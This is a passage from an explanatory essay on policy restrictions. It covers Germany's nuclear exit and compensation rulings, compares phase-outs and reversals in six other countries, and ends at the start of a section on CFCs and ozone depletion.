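Companies could transfer production rights between plants, usually from an older reactor to a newer one. Suppose an old reactor had 20 terawatt-hours left and its owner closed it early to avoid expensive repairs. A newer reactor producing 10 terawatt-hours a year could then use those rights to run for two more years. As with the American trading in lead rights, the total stayed the same while companies chose the cheapest place to use the rights.

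The production rights served as compensation. The operators had previously been allowed to run their plants without a time limit, and they accepted a limit in return for a guaranteed amount of output. The arrangement cost the government no money. It also reduced conflict, since the operators' later lawsuits did not challenge the 2002 decision to end nuclear power.

However, the law set no closing dates. A reactor that stood idle or ran at low power kept its unused rights to generate electricity, so an operator could delay closing an old plant until a friendlier government took over. The oldest reactors were due to run out of rights around the 2009 election, and some operators made their rights last until after it.

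### The extension of 2010 and its reversal

The Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats won the 2009 election. Chancellor Angela Merkel's new coalition described nuclear power as a "bridging technology" that Germany would need until renewable energy could replace it. In late 2010 parliament raised the amount of electricity the reactors were allowed to produce, enough for 8 extra years at the older plants and 14 at the newer ones, or about 12 on average. It kept the ban on new plants. The government also introduced a tax on nuclear fuel, which took some of the extra profit.

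In demand-pull terms, the incumbents succeeded. Four companies had agreed to a restriction, kept their plants running, and obtained a much weaker version of it eight years later. At €1 million per reactor per day, 12 more years of operation for 17 reactors would have been worth about €74 billion before tax.

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, causing three reactor cores to melt down. Within days, Merkel's government ordered the oldest German reactors to shut down for three months while experts reviewed their safety. On June 30, parliament voted 513 to 79 to make the exit permanent and faster. The new law cancelled the extra production rights granted in 2010 and, for the first time, set a closing date for every plant. Eight reactors never restarted, and the last three were to close by the end of 2022.

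The Fukushima accident gave German regulators little new information about German reactors. The Federal Constitutional Court later acknowledged that the accident had revealed no new dangers, but held that parliament could still respond to it. The court reasoned that using such a risky technology depends on whether the public accepts the risk, so an event that only makes people more aware of the risk can be a reason to act.

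Elections also mattered. Two weeks after the accident, the Christian Democrats lost Baden-Württemberg, a state they had governed for almost sixty years, and the Greens took over its government. Merkel said that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. The two motives are hard to separate, because a politician who had lost faith in nuclear power and one who feared losing votes would have done the same thing.

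In 2011, Parliament mostly restored the timetable of the 2002 agreement, under which the newest reactors would probably have used up their generation rights in the early 2020s anyway. The new law replaced the limit on output with a time limit, which operators could not extend by running their plants more slowly.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put the timetable under severe pressure. Russia had supplied more than half of Germany's natural gas imports, and energy prices rose sharply as those deliveries shrank. The Free Democrats, by then part of Olaf Scholz's government, wanted to keep the last three reactors running longer, while the Greens wanted to keep at most two of them in reserve. In October 2022 Scholz settled the dispute by letting all three run until April 15, 2023, three and a half months past the deadline, but only on the fuel they already had.

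### What the Constitutional Court required

The operators challenged the 2011 law as a violation of their right to property. Government-owned companies normally cannot invoke basic rights in Germany, but the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) made an exception for Vattenfall, which belongs entirely to another EU member state.

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the exit in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). A central question was whether the law counted as an expropriation, which would have required compensation. The court held that an expropriation happens only if the state, or someone it favours, acquires the property. Nobody had taken over the reactors or the production rights, so the law only limited how the owners could use them. Parliament has wide freedom to set such limits for nuclear plants, which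 affect the public more than most property does.

A limit on property can still be unfair, however, and the judges considered each kind of loss separately.

| What the operators lost | Did the state owe them something? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Production rights added in 2010 | No | Parliament had granted them for political reasons, and they had existed too briefly for companies to adapt to them |
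| Production rights of 2002 that a company could not use before its closing dates | Yes | They had made up for the loss of unlimited operation, and competitors could use all of theirs |
| Investments made because of the 2010 extension | Yes, if made between December 8, 2010 and March 16, 2011 | Parliament had encouraged them and then changed course within the same term |

The investments in the last row are reliance investments, meaning money a firm spent because the law in force allowed the activity. The judges did not protect every such investment. Companies must normally accept that rules change, and nobody can claim twice for the same loss. But here parliament abandoned a long-term policy within about three months of announcing it, so the companies had no reason to expect the change.

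The operators received no compensation for their largest loss, the 12 extra years of operation granted in 2010. The €74 billion estimate for that extension overstates what they could have earned, since it ignores the fuel tax and the later fall in electricity prices, but the 12 years were still worth far more than the other two losses. A company that obtains a favour from one government cannot count on compensation when the next government, or even the same one, withdraws it.

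Parliament could have avoided some of the compensation costs. Some companies had more time than they needed to use their 2002 rights, while RWE and Vattenfall had too little. The judges pointed out that closing the plants in a different order could have solved this problem without delaying the end of nuclear power. They gave parliament until June 30, 2018, to fix the law, which stayed in force in the meantime.

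### The failed law of 2018

Parliament passed a new law in July 2018, shortly after the deadline. Companies could claim money from the state for rights they could not use, but only after trying to sell them to another operator on "adequate" terms. The government expected to pay about €1 billion in total, with the final amount to follow in 2023, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Court forces Germany to revisit phase-out compensation for nuclear operators*.

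Vattenfall went back to the Constitutional Court and won again in September 2020. In *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the judges explained that the law had never come into force. It was to take effect only once the European Commission had approved it or issued a binding statement that no approval was necessary. The government had only an informal, non-binding letter from Commission officials.

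The law would also have failed because of its content. A seller could not know in advance which terms would later count as adequate, so it had to accept a possibly bad price for its rights or risk getting nothing from the state. The rules for Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, two plants that Vattenfall owned with E.ON, were also unclear and might have reduced Vattenfall's claim twice.

The government lost twice in court over compensation, but neither ruling threatened the exit. In both cases the judges objected only to the way parliament had dealt with the operators' losses, and the reactors continued to close on schedule. The environment minister, Svenja Schulze, called the second ruling a marginal matter.

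### The settlement of 2021

In March 2021 the government and the four operators settled. The table shows the payments reported in Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*.

| Company | Payment, € millions |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 |
| RWE | 880 |
| EnBW | 80 |
| E.ON | 42.5 |
| **Total** | **2,427.5** |

In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits over the exit. These included a case that Vattenfall had brought in 2012 before an investment tribunal in Washington, seeking about €4.7 billion plus interest. Vattenfall received less than a third of that sum in the settlement. When the Constitutional Court ruled in 2016, press estimates of the industry's possible claims reached about €19 billion, nearly eight times what the four companies eventually received.

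E.ON did especially badly. After the 2016 ruling, it said it had invested several hundred million euros because of the extension (Flux Energie, *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court*). It received €42.5 million in compensation, partly because the court protected only investments made in a window of about three months. E.ON could also use its 2002 production rights, so it had no large claim for those.

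Jochen Flasbarth, a senior official in the environment ministry, had another explanation for the low price. He thought the companies had settled for less because the German energy industry was by then "completely oriented towards renewables". Flasbarth was defending a deal his own ministry had negotiated, but it is plausible that firms with new businesses to build saw little value in fighting the government for several more years. Friends of the Earth Germany, however, thought the state had paid far too much.

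### The fuel tax and the waste fund

Two other transactions involved more money than the settlement. The first was a refund of the fuel tax of 2010, which the government had kept even after cancelling the extension that had justified the tax. In April 2017 the Constitutional Court declared the tax void from the start, and the state had to return everything it had collected, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Energy & Infrastructure* explains. The refunds came to about €6.3 billion before interest, roughly two and a half times the later settlement. They left the operators much better off, but they returned money the state should never have taken and were not compensation for the exit.

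Under German law, the operators also had to pay for storing their nuclear waste, and nobody knew what that would cost. By 2016 their profits had fallen so far that the government worried they might go bankrupt before the costs came due. In July 2017 the operators paid about €24 billion into a state fund, including an extra charge of about 35 percent for the risk of higher costs. The state took over the storage and final disposal of the waste, while the companies remained responsible for dismantling their plants.

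The waste deal may have been the more valuable form of compensation, because the companies made a large but certain payment to get rid of a liability with no upper limit. Germany still has no site for its most dangerous waste, and a repository may take many decades to open. If the cost exceeds what the fund can earn on its investments, taxpayers will have to make up the difference. The deal also removed a major reason for the companies to stay in nuclear power.

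The operators received production rights in 2002, before they had to close anything, and those rights helped the government win their consent. The later cash payments ended the lawsuits and left the companies with little reason to reopen the question. But they came between 2017 and 2021, long after the first eight reactors had shut down, so they cannot have secured the 2011 law. The Canadian payments to asbestos towns also came after the decisive closures.

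### What the exit cost society

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha made the best-known estimate of the exit's social cost. Deschenes (2022) summarizes their method and results in *Out of phase*. The three economists collected hourly data on German power plants from 2010 to 2019 and trained a machine learning model to predict how much electricity each plant would produce, based on inputs such as demand, coal and gas prices, wind and solar output, and transmission limits.

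They then ran the model twice, once with the reactor closures that followed Fukushima and once without them. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the exit. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output, even when the model included faster growth in renewables. Finally, the economists estimated the extra air pollution, the number of deaths it caused, and the monetary value of those deaths and the other effects.

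The study estimated that the exit cost €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Wholesale electricity prices also rose. An earlier version, from 2019, had estimated a cost of about $12 billion and about 1,100 additional deaths a year. The deaths accounted for more than 70 percent of that cost, which implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death. The cost estimate therefore depends heavily on the value economists place on a life.

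The exit also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of nuclear waste. Deschenes concedes that these benefits are hard to quantify, but a rough calculation suggests that they would have to be implausibly large to justify an annual cost of €3–8 billion. If a major accident cost €500 billion, the eight closed reactors would have needed a combined 0.6 to 1.6 percent chance of causing one each year, or one accident every 60 to 170 years. The world has seen two accidents on that scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 years of combined reactor operation. At that rate, eight reactors would cause one every 1,250 years.

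A better objection is that the model holds many political decisions fixed. If Germany had kept its reactors, it might have built less wind and solar power, or the government might have closed coal plants sooner. Data on power plants cannot test these possibilities. The annual cost also should not be projected into the future, since German coal power fell by more than half between 2013 and 2024.

Newer estimates of the deaths differ widely. The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* also used hourly data and attributed 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases to the closure of all 17 reactors. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, put the toll at 24,000 premature deaths by March 2026.

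WePlanet's estimate that the extra carbon dioxide cost €74 billion is probably too high. At the group's price of €78 a tonne, it implies about 950 million tonnes of emissions. WePlanet put the lost nuclear output at 1,100 terawatt-hours, so each lost megawatt-hour would have added about 0.86 tonnes. Coal plants emit roughly that much per megawatt-hour, so the calculation seems to assume that the reactors would have replaced coal almost one for one. However, Jarvis and colleagues found that imports also filled part of the gap.

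A separate dispute concerns the cost of Germany's whole energy policy. *What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?* (Emblemsvåg, 2024) argued that keeping the existing reactors, or building more, would have cut emissions further for much less money than expanding renewables. *Critical response to the scientific article*, from the research institute Fraunhofer ISI, called the method fundamentally flawed and identified apparent errors in the data, such as a figure for wind power investment in 2002 that was about four times too high. This criticism does not affect the estimate by Jarvis and colleagues, who asked a narrower question and used a different method.

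Even by the lower estimates, the exit probably caused thousands of deaths. Evidence of harm helped sustain the restrictions on lead and asbestos, but Germany's restriction survived even though most of the health evidence was against it. Deschenes suggests that voters did not react more strongly because many Germans remembered the fear that followed the 1986 Chernobyl accident, whereas nobody can say which deaths a particular coal plant caused.

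### Why the exit has survived

The 2011 law has been in force for more than 15 years and reduced the use of nuclear power from the start. It survived lawsuits, several changes of government and an energy crisis, so it counts as a restriction that held. The complete shutdown has lasted only three years so far. The 2002 limits did not hold, because parliament loosened them after eight years. The ban on new plants that came with them is still in force.

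The usual explanation for Germany's nuclear exit is the country's anti-nuclear movement. The movement grew out of local protests in the 1970s, such as the occupation of a planned reactor site at Wyhl in the southwest, and helped give rise to the Green party. Its supporters could therefore vote for a party that might make the exit a condition of joining a government. In a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out.

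But the movement was also strong in 2010, when large demonstrations failed to stop the extension. By the time the last reactors closed, most of the public had changed its mind. In an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59 percent thought the exit was a mistake and 34 percent thought it was right. Popular support can help explain the 2011 decision, but not why nobody reversed it after 2023.

Competition between parties explains more of why the exit held. After Fukushima, all the large parties voted for it, so none could attack it without attacking its own record. The Greens and Social Democrats continued to defend it, and every federal government since 2013 has included at least one of them, so any attempt to restore nuclear power would have risked breaking up the coalition.

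The biggest change since 2010 is that the operators are less interested in long extensions. That year all four companies lobbied to run their reactors longer, and they had working plants, trained staff and about €6 billion a year to gain. By the 2020s they had spent a decade planning for closure, moved their investment to renewables and grids, settled their claims and handed over their waste. The gas crisis gave them a good opportunity to demand another long extension, but they did not campaign for one as they had in 2010.

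Each year of dismantling has made it harder for Germany to return to nuclear power. German law requires operators to start dismantling a plant soon after it closes, so a later government cannot simply switch the reactors back on. Workers remove the fuel, clean radioactive deposits out of the pipes with chemicals that can damage equipment, and cut up large components. In October 2025, RWE demolished the two cooling towers at its Gundremmingen plant in Bavaria.

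Closing dates gave the nuclear companies a reason to invest elsewhere, and once they did, they had less reason to oppose dismantling the plants. Large American refiners likewise had less reason to oppose restrictions on leaded gasoline once they had invested in unleaded. But the German government also had to compensate companies for nuclear investments it had encouraged in 2010.

### The pressure to restart in 2026

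High electricity prices and worries about industry have revived the debate. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Economy Minister Katherina Reiche, arguing that the recently closed reactors could run again and provide cheap electricity without breaking climate targets. According to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), they asked the government to stop dismantling the reactors, change the Atomic Energy Act, simplify licensing and create incentives for investors.

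The managers relied on a report by two groups that favour nuclear power, the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the association Nuklearia. The report found that Germany could modernize up to 14 reactors and that their electricity would be cheap enough to attract investors without government support, though no investor has yet put up the money. It assumed that dismantling would stop and preparations for a restart would begin in January 2027.

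The letter also concedes that the present owners have "no interest" in running the reactors again under current conditions. Its signatories blame electricity market rules for this and say that only nuclear law keeps other investors away. If they are right, commercial demand for nuclear power in Germany still exists, but it no longer comes from the present owners. A new investor would have to buy a partly dismantled plant, find staff and fuel, and trust that no later government would close the plant again.

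In March 2026, the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) proposed a nuclear restart in parliament. CNA's report on the German debate (2026) describes firm resistance from people who had grown up with the anti-nuclear movement. The AfD and Merz's Christian Democrats together hold a majority of seats and could change the law. But the Christian Democrats refuse to work with the AfD, and they govern with the Social Democrats, who oppose a return to nuclear power.

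Merz agrees with much of the criticism. In January 2026 he called the exit a serious strategic mistake, and in March he said he regretted it but that it was irreversible. Reiche has shown more interest in new technologies, such as small modular reactors and nuclear fusion, than in the old plants. Before the 2025 election, their party had promised to examine whether the last reactors could restart, but the later coalition agreement did not include a restart.

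Others have also questioned the exit. Robert Habeck, the Green economy minister when the last reactors closed, has said that reactors left running could have supplied additional electricity at low cost, according to news.de's *Robert Habeck*. Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the expert council of the think tank R21 called for a larger role for nuclear power. So far, critics of the exit have not produced a bill that parliament could pass.

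The government seems ready, however, to invest in another part of the nuclear industry. Britain and the Netherlands each own a third of Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for reactor fuel and has a plant at Gronau in northwestern Germany. E.ON and RWE share the remaining third. In November, taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) relayed reports that the German state wanted to take a one-third stake for geostrategic reasons. The government and the companies declined to comment. Citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, Stenlund's *Tysklands energiplan* (2026) put the price of the two companies' shares at about €4 billion. It said the aim was to keep an important fuel producer under European control.

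If the purchase goes ahead, E.ON and RWE will get more for their share of a fuel company than all four operators together received in the 2021 settlement, and will give up one of their last links to nuclear power. The purchase is not a step towards restarting reactors. The exit laws never covered uranium enrichment, so it does not conflict with the exit either.

The Atomic Energy Act still bars authorities from licensing new plants of any size, including small modular reactors, to produce electricity commercially by nuclear fission. Existing reactors have also lost their right to generate electricity, the last three on April 15, 2023. The act does not ban research reactors, fuel production or imports of nuclear electricity from countries such as France. The constitution does not require the exit. The Constitutional Court ruled only that parliament was free to choose it, so a new majority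 could repeal both bans with an ordinary law. Finding a company willing to rebuild and run the plants would be harder.

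## Nuclear exits that other countries reversed or are reconsidering

Sweden, Belgium, Switzerland, Italy, Taiwan and Spain also restricted nuclear power, mostly for the same reasons as Germany. Voters and politicians feared an accident, the country had no permanent site for its waste, or politicians needed the support of anti-nuclear parties. Sweden and Belgium have since repealed their phase-outs, and the other four are reconsidering their restrictions. The technology and the arguments were much the same everywhere, so they can't be the main reason the outcomes differed.

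### Sweden

In March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, Sweden held an advisory referendum on nuclear power. Voters chose among three options, all of which would eventually end its use. About 39 percent wanted to close the six operating reactors within ten years. Another 58 percent split between two similar options, which let the utilities finish six more reactors and phase out all twelve as electricity supply allowed. Parliament then set 2010 as the final date. The vote therefore led at first to an expansion, from six reactors to twelve in 1985.

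After the Chernobyl accident, Sweden's parliament decided to close two reactors in the mid-1990s, but it cancelled that plan in 1991. In 1997 it also dropped the 2010 deadline for closing all reactors and passed a law that let the government close individual reactors if it compensated the owner. The government used this law to close Barsebäck, a two-reactor plant about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen that Danish governments had long wanted shut. The owner, Sydkraft, sued and lost. One reactor shut down in November 1999 and the other in May 2005.

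Sydkraft received much of its compensation as a share in another nuclear plant, Ringhals, which belonged to the state-owned utility Vattenfall, and the state paid Vattenfall several billion kronor in turn. This settled the dispute but gave Sydkraft a continuing reason to defend nuclear power. Germany's payments, by contrast, helped the operators leave nuclear power altogether.

Sweden's parliament repealed the phase-out in June 2010 by 174 votes to 172, allowing companies to replace up to ten old reactors with new ones at the same sites. The Centre party, which had led the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s, made the repeal possible by agreeing to it as part of a centre-right government. But no company built a replacement. Between 2015 and 2020, the owners closed four more reactors, twice as many as the phase-out had closed, because electricity was cheap, a tax on nuclear capacity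 was high and safety upgrades were expensive.

A later government abolished the limit of ten reactors and offered large subsidies. The most advanced project belongs to Videberg Kraft, which plans to build three small Rolls-Royce SMR reactors next to Ringhals. World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026) reports that the state will buy 60 percent of the company for up to 1.8 billion kronor and may add up to 34.3 billion (about $3.6 billion) during construction. The state will also lend money and guarantee a price for the electricity. It will pay the difference when the market price is below an agreed level, and the company will pay the state when the price is above it. The European Commission has to approve this aid, probably in late 2027, and the first reactor could start in the mid-2030s.

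In June 2026 a government inquiry also proposed new compensation for companies whose nuclear plants close because of political decisions (Regeringskansliet, *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas*, 2026). This would reassure investors and make another phase-out more expensive. Compensation can therefore protect either a technology or a restriction on it, depending on when the government offers it.

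The September 2026 election briefly put Sweden's nuclear expansion in doubt. The Centre party had promised to support a government led by the Social Democrats, who won the most votes but could not form one. *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (Cunnane, 2026) reports that on November 29 the Centre party instead joined three centre-right parties in a coalition agreement that continues the planned expansion.

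### Belgium

Belgium's law of January 31, 2003 banned new nuclear plants and required all seven existing reactors to close after 40 years of operation, between 2015 and 2025. The law gave the owners no compensation, on the reasoning that 40 years was long enough to recover their investment. The reactors supplied more than half of the country's electricity. The Greens had pushed for the law while in government, but they lost heavily in the election that May and left office twelve years before the first reactor was due to close.

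Belgium's parliament amended the nuclear phase-out law in 2013 and 2015 to let the three oldest reactors run until 2025, which pushed most of the closures into the same few years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government decided to keep the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035. The Greens, who had demanded the phase-out, were back in the coalition by then and negotiated the extension because they held the energy ministry.

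The operator, Electrabel, and its French parent Engie bargained hard. Under the final agreement, the state became half-owner of the two reactors and took over Engie's responsibility for nuclear waste in return for €15 billion (World Nuclear News, *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended*, 2026). German operators had made a similar waste deal as they left nuclear power, but Engie got its deal for agreeing to stay in the industry.

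In May 2025 the federal parliament repealed the 2003 law by a large majority. Repeal did not save the older reactors, however.

| Reactor | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Doel 3 | Closed September 2022 |
| Tihange 2 | Closed January 2023 |
| Doel 1 | Closed February 2025 |
| Tihange 1 | Closed September 2025 |
| Doel 2 | Closed late 2025 |
| Tihange 3 | Restarted July 2025 after an overhaul |
| Doel 4 | Restarted October 2025 after an overhaul |

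Two of the five closures came after the repeal. Engie had prepared for years to shut these plants, and in 2025 it said that nuclear power no longer fitted its strategy. Keeping an old reactor running would have required new safety studies, upgrades and fuel, which the repeal alone could not provide.

The government has responded by trying to buy the whole business, including the closed reactors and their staff, and to take on the cost of dismantling those reactors. Talks began in April 2026, but the two sides still disagree about the price and have twice postponed their target date, most recently to December 12. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws to force a takeover if the talks fail, according to press reports cited in The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). Demand for nuclear power helped overturn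 the Belgian restriction, but that demand came from the government, and the incumbent wanted to sell.

### Switzerland and Italy

Swiss voters approved a ban on new nuclear plants in 2017, six years after the Fukushima accident. The law set no closing dates for existing reactors, and their owners received no compensation. Reactors may run for as long as the regulator considers them safe. One has since closed because its owner thought further investment would be unprofitable, and four still operate.

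In June 2026 the Swiss parliament voted to lift the ban. Opponents then collected more than 131,800 signatures to force a popular vote, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation* gives the date as February 28, 2027. The ban remains in force until then, though it has hardly been tested, since no company was close to building a plant when the ban began.

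Italy gave up nuclear power much faster. It held a referendum in November 1987, the year after Chernobyl. The questions were technical, such as whether the state could override local councils when it chose sites, but politicians took the result as a verdict on nuclear power. All Italian reactors had closed by 1990, and electricity customers reimbursed the state-owned utility, Enel, through their bills. In 2009 Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to return to nuclear power, and Enel agreed with its French counterpart, EDF, to study building at least four large reactors. Voters stopped the plan in a second referendum in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, with about 94 percent against it.

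The Italian exit therefore counts as a restriction that held. Italy has had no nuclear generation for more than 35 years, and a government and a utility that both wanted to build reactors failed to reverse the exit. But Italy gave up relatively little at the start, since reactors supplied only about 5 percent of its electricity in 1986. Italians also still use some nuclear power, because they import a large amount of electricity from countries with reactors, including France.

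On September 23, 2026, the Italian Senate gave final approval to a law meant to bring nuclear power back. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) stresses that the law neither authorises a plant nor chooses a site. It gives the government 12 months to write the detailed rules on building and running plants and handling their waste.

### Taiwan and Spain

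Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party won the 2016 election with a promise to end nuclear power by 2025. All six reactors had 40-year licences, and the government planned to let them expire. Parliament wrote the policy into the Electricity Act. Voters removed that clause in a referendum in November 2018, but the closures continued, and in 2019 the government announced that it would not extend any licences. Taipower, which owned the reactors, was a state-owned company, so it could not oppose the policy independently, and it received no compensation. The last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, shut down in May 2025.

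Days earlier, the opposition majority in parliament had passed a law that lets reactors run for 60 years. In August 2025 a referendum on restarting Maanshan won about 74 percent of the vote, but the 4.3 million votes in favour fell short of the required quarter of the electorate, about 5 million. A second referendum passed on November 28, 2026, with 7.4 million votes for abandoning the "nuclear-free homeland" policy and 4.6 million against. The second vote took place alongside local elections, and turnout rose from 29.5 to 62.8 percent, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026). The share in favour fell to 62 percent, so although the two questions differed, higher turnout probably explains the second result better than a change of opinion does.

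The vote does not itself repeal any law or restart a reactor, as World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) notes. But Taipower had already submitted a restart plan for Maanshan in March 2026, and the regulator finished reviewing it in September. The plant could run again in about two years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan votes to reopen door to nuclear power use*. Business groups want it sooner. Liu's *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (2026) reports that by the end of August, Taipower's gas had cost over NT$70 billion (about $2.2 billion) more than it would have at prewar prices.

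Spain has not closed any reactor under its current plan. In 2019 the owners and the government agreed on a schedule for closing all seven reactors, which supply about 20 percent of the country's electricity. Four were to close by the end of 2030 and the other three by 2035. The plan included no payment for lost production. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) quotes a representative of a Spanish clean energy trade association who in 2024 still described Germany as the model to follow.

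The owners of Spain's Almaraz nuclear plant changed their minds before the first closure date. In October 2025 the operator asked to run both reactors until June 2030, instead of closing one in October 2027 and the other a year later. Pedro Sánchez's centre-left government agreed in August 2026, citing the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East and the risk of price spikes. World Nuclear News' *Government approves extended operation of Almaraz plant* (2026) reports that the ministry called the extension limited and kept the phase-out's final date of 2035. If both reactors run at about 90 percent of capacity, the extra months will generate roughly 34 terawatt-hours.

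The 2035 date may not last either. Right-wing parties won the election of November 29, 2026, and the centre-right People's Party wants to form a coalition with the far-right Vox. Both promised in their manifestos to repeal the closure plan, according to Europa Press' *La derogación del cierre nuclear, promesa y reto* (2026). They have not yet formed a government, so the schedule still applies.

### Do long schedules invite repeal?

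A distant closing date lets a government take credit for an exit and leave the difficult part to its successors. It also gives opponents more chances to win power before anything closes. Belgium held four federal elections between the 2003 law and the first closing date, and six before the last closing date. If each election had a one-in-five chance of producing a majority for repeal, a restriction would survive three elections about 51 percent of the time, six elections 26 percent and eight elections 17 percent. Real elections are not independent, but the risk of repeal still accumulates.

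The table orders the exits by how long each country allowed before its last reactor had to close. Switzerland is missing because it never set a date.

| Exit | Years allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1987 | No formal schedule; took about 3 | All reactors closed; none has run since |
| Taiwan, 2016 | 9 | All closed on time; restart now under review |
| Germany, 2011 | 11 | All closed, the last three and a half months late |
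| Spain, 2019 | 16 | None closed; first two closures postponed |
| Belgium, 2003 | 22 | Five of seven closed; law repealed |
| Sweden, 1980 | 30 | Two of twelve closed by the state; law repealed |

The pattern fits the idea well. The three fastest exits reached zero, while the three slowest either did not or have not so far. Germany's earlier law also fits, since it spread the closures over about twenty years and parliament loosened it after eight.

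But the length of a phase-out schedule partly reflects how hard the exit was. Italy could close its reactors quickly because they supplied so little of its electricity, whereas Sweden and Belgium came to depend on theirs for about half. A country that depends heavily on nuclear power needs more time to replace it and has more reason to reverse the decision. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of a long schedule from the effect of that dependence.

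Long schedules have also worked for other technologies. The United States took more than twenty years to remove lead from gasoline, and the European Union gave its members over five years to ban chrysotile. But the American limits tightened along the way and made refiners invest early, whereas Sweden's deadline required nothing from reactor owners for decades. Belgium's required nothing for twelve years, and parliament then moved the first closure dates. Repeal seems to result more from long periods in which nobody has to act than from late final dates.

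Taiwan finished its nuclear exit in nine years and still faces a restart, so closing the reactors quickly did not settle whether the exit would last. It did make a return to nuclear power harder, because Taipower now has to inspect and refurbish a closed plant, whereas Spain could extend Almaraz's operation with a ministerial order.

### What else separated these countries from Germany

Energy prices rose sharply after 2022, and countries with reactors still running could respond by keeping them open. Belgium still had all seven of its reactors when Russia invaded Ukraine, and Spain still had all seven of its own in 2026. Germany could also have extended its last three, but they supplied only about 6 percent of its electricity, so an extension offered much less relief than it would have ten years earlier.

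The owners' wishes only partly explain these reversals. Spain fits the demand-pull argument best, because utilities that had accepted a closing date asked for more time once their electricity became more valuable. Taiwan's owner followed government instructions, first to close its reactors and then to plan a restart. Belgium extended its reactors' lives even though their owner, Engie, was reluctant. That reluctance made the reversal slower and more expensive, and the Belgian state has had to become an investor. Germany's government has shown no interest in investing in reactors.

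Changes of coalition mattered in nearly every case. Sweden's repeal passed by two votes after one party changed its position, and Belgium's came three months after a new government took office. In Spain, the People's Party is willing to govern with Vox, whereas Germany's Christian Democrats rule out working with the AfD. Germany's exit may therefore depend partly on a refusal that is unrelated to energy.

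By early December 2026, only Sweden and Belgium were getting electricity as a result of their reversals. Sweden's six remaining reactors have run well past the old 2010 deadline, and Belgium's two provide about 2 gigawatts that the 2003 law would have ended in 2025. Spain's extension will not provide any additional electricity until October 2027. Taiwan has a restart plan but no operating reactor, Italy has a law without detailed rules, and Switzerland's change still needs voters' approval. None of the six countries has started building a new reactor since its reversal began. Sweden is the closest, but investors there waited for the state to take most of the risk. This only weakly supports the demand-pull argument, because high prices gave governments a reason to keep existing reactors but so far have not led companies to build new ones with their own money.

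## Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) damage the ozone layer wherever people release them, so the restriction had to be worldwide, unlike the nuclear exits, which were national decisions. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when good substitutes for many uses were still years away.

### What CFCs did and what they were worth

In 1928 Thomas Midgley, who had discovered the lead additive, began leading the development of CFCs for General Motors' refrigerator business. In a refrigerator, a liquid evaporates inside the cabinet and absorbs heat. A compressor then helps turn the vapour back into liquid outside the cabinet, which releases the heat. Earlier refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide were toxic, and some could burn. To show that CFCs were safer, Midgley inhaled some in front of an audience of chemists in 1930 and blew out a candle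 with it.

Manufacturers went on to use CFCs to push paint and deodorant out of spray cans, form the bubbles in plastic foam and clean circuit boards. By 1986 the world was using about 1.1 million metric tons a year. Spray cans, foams and refrigeration each accounted for roughly a quarter, and solvents for most of the rest.

The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year. By industry estimates, Americans alone owned about $135 billion worth of equipment that depended on the gases, so a sudden ban would have hurt customers much more than producers.

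### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. In the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. CFCs hardly react with anything lower down, which made them safe indoors but also lets them survive for decades while air currents carry them upwards. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which start a repeating cycle:

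1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. In the second, the chlorine loses that oxygen to a free oxygen atom and can then react with another ozone molecule. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound.

Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica. A ring of winter winds, the polar vortex, traps air cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn stable chlorine compounds back into reactive ones. When sunlight returns in spring, pairs of ClO molecules join and then split, releasing their chlorine without needing free oxygen atoms.

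### The evidence and the first controls

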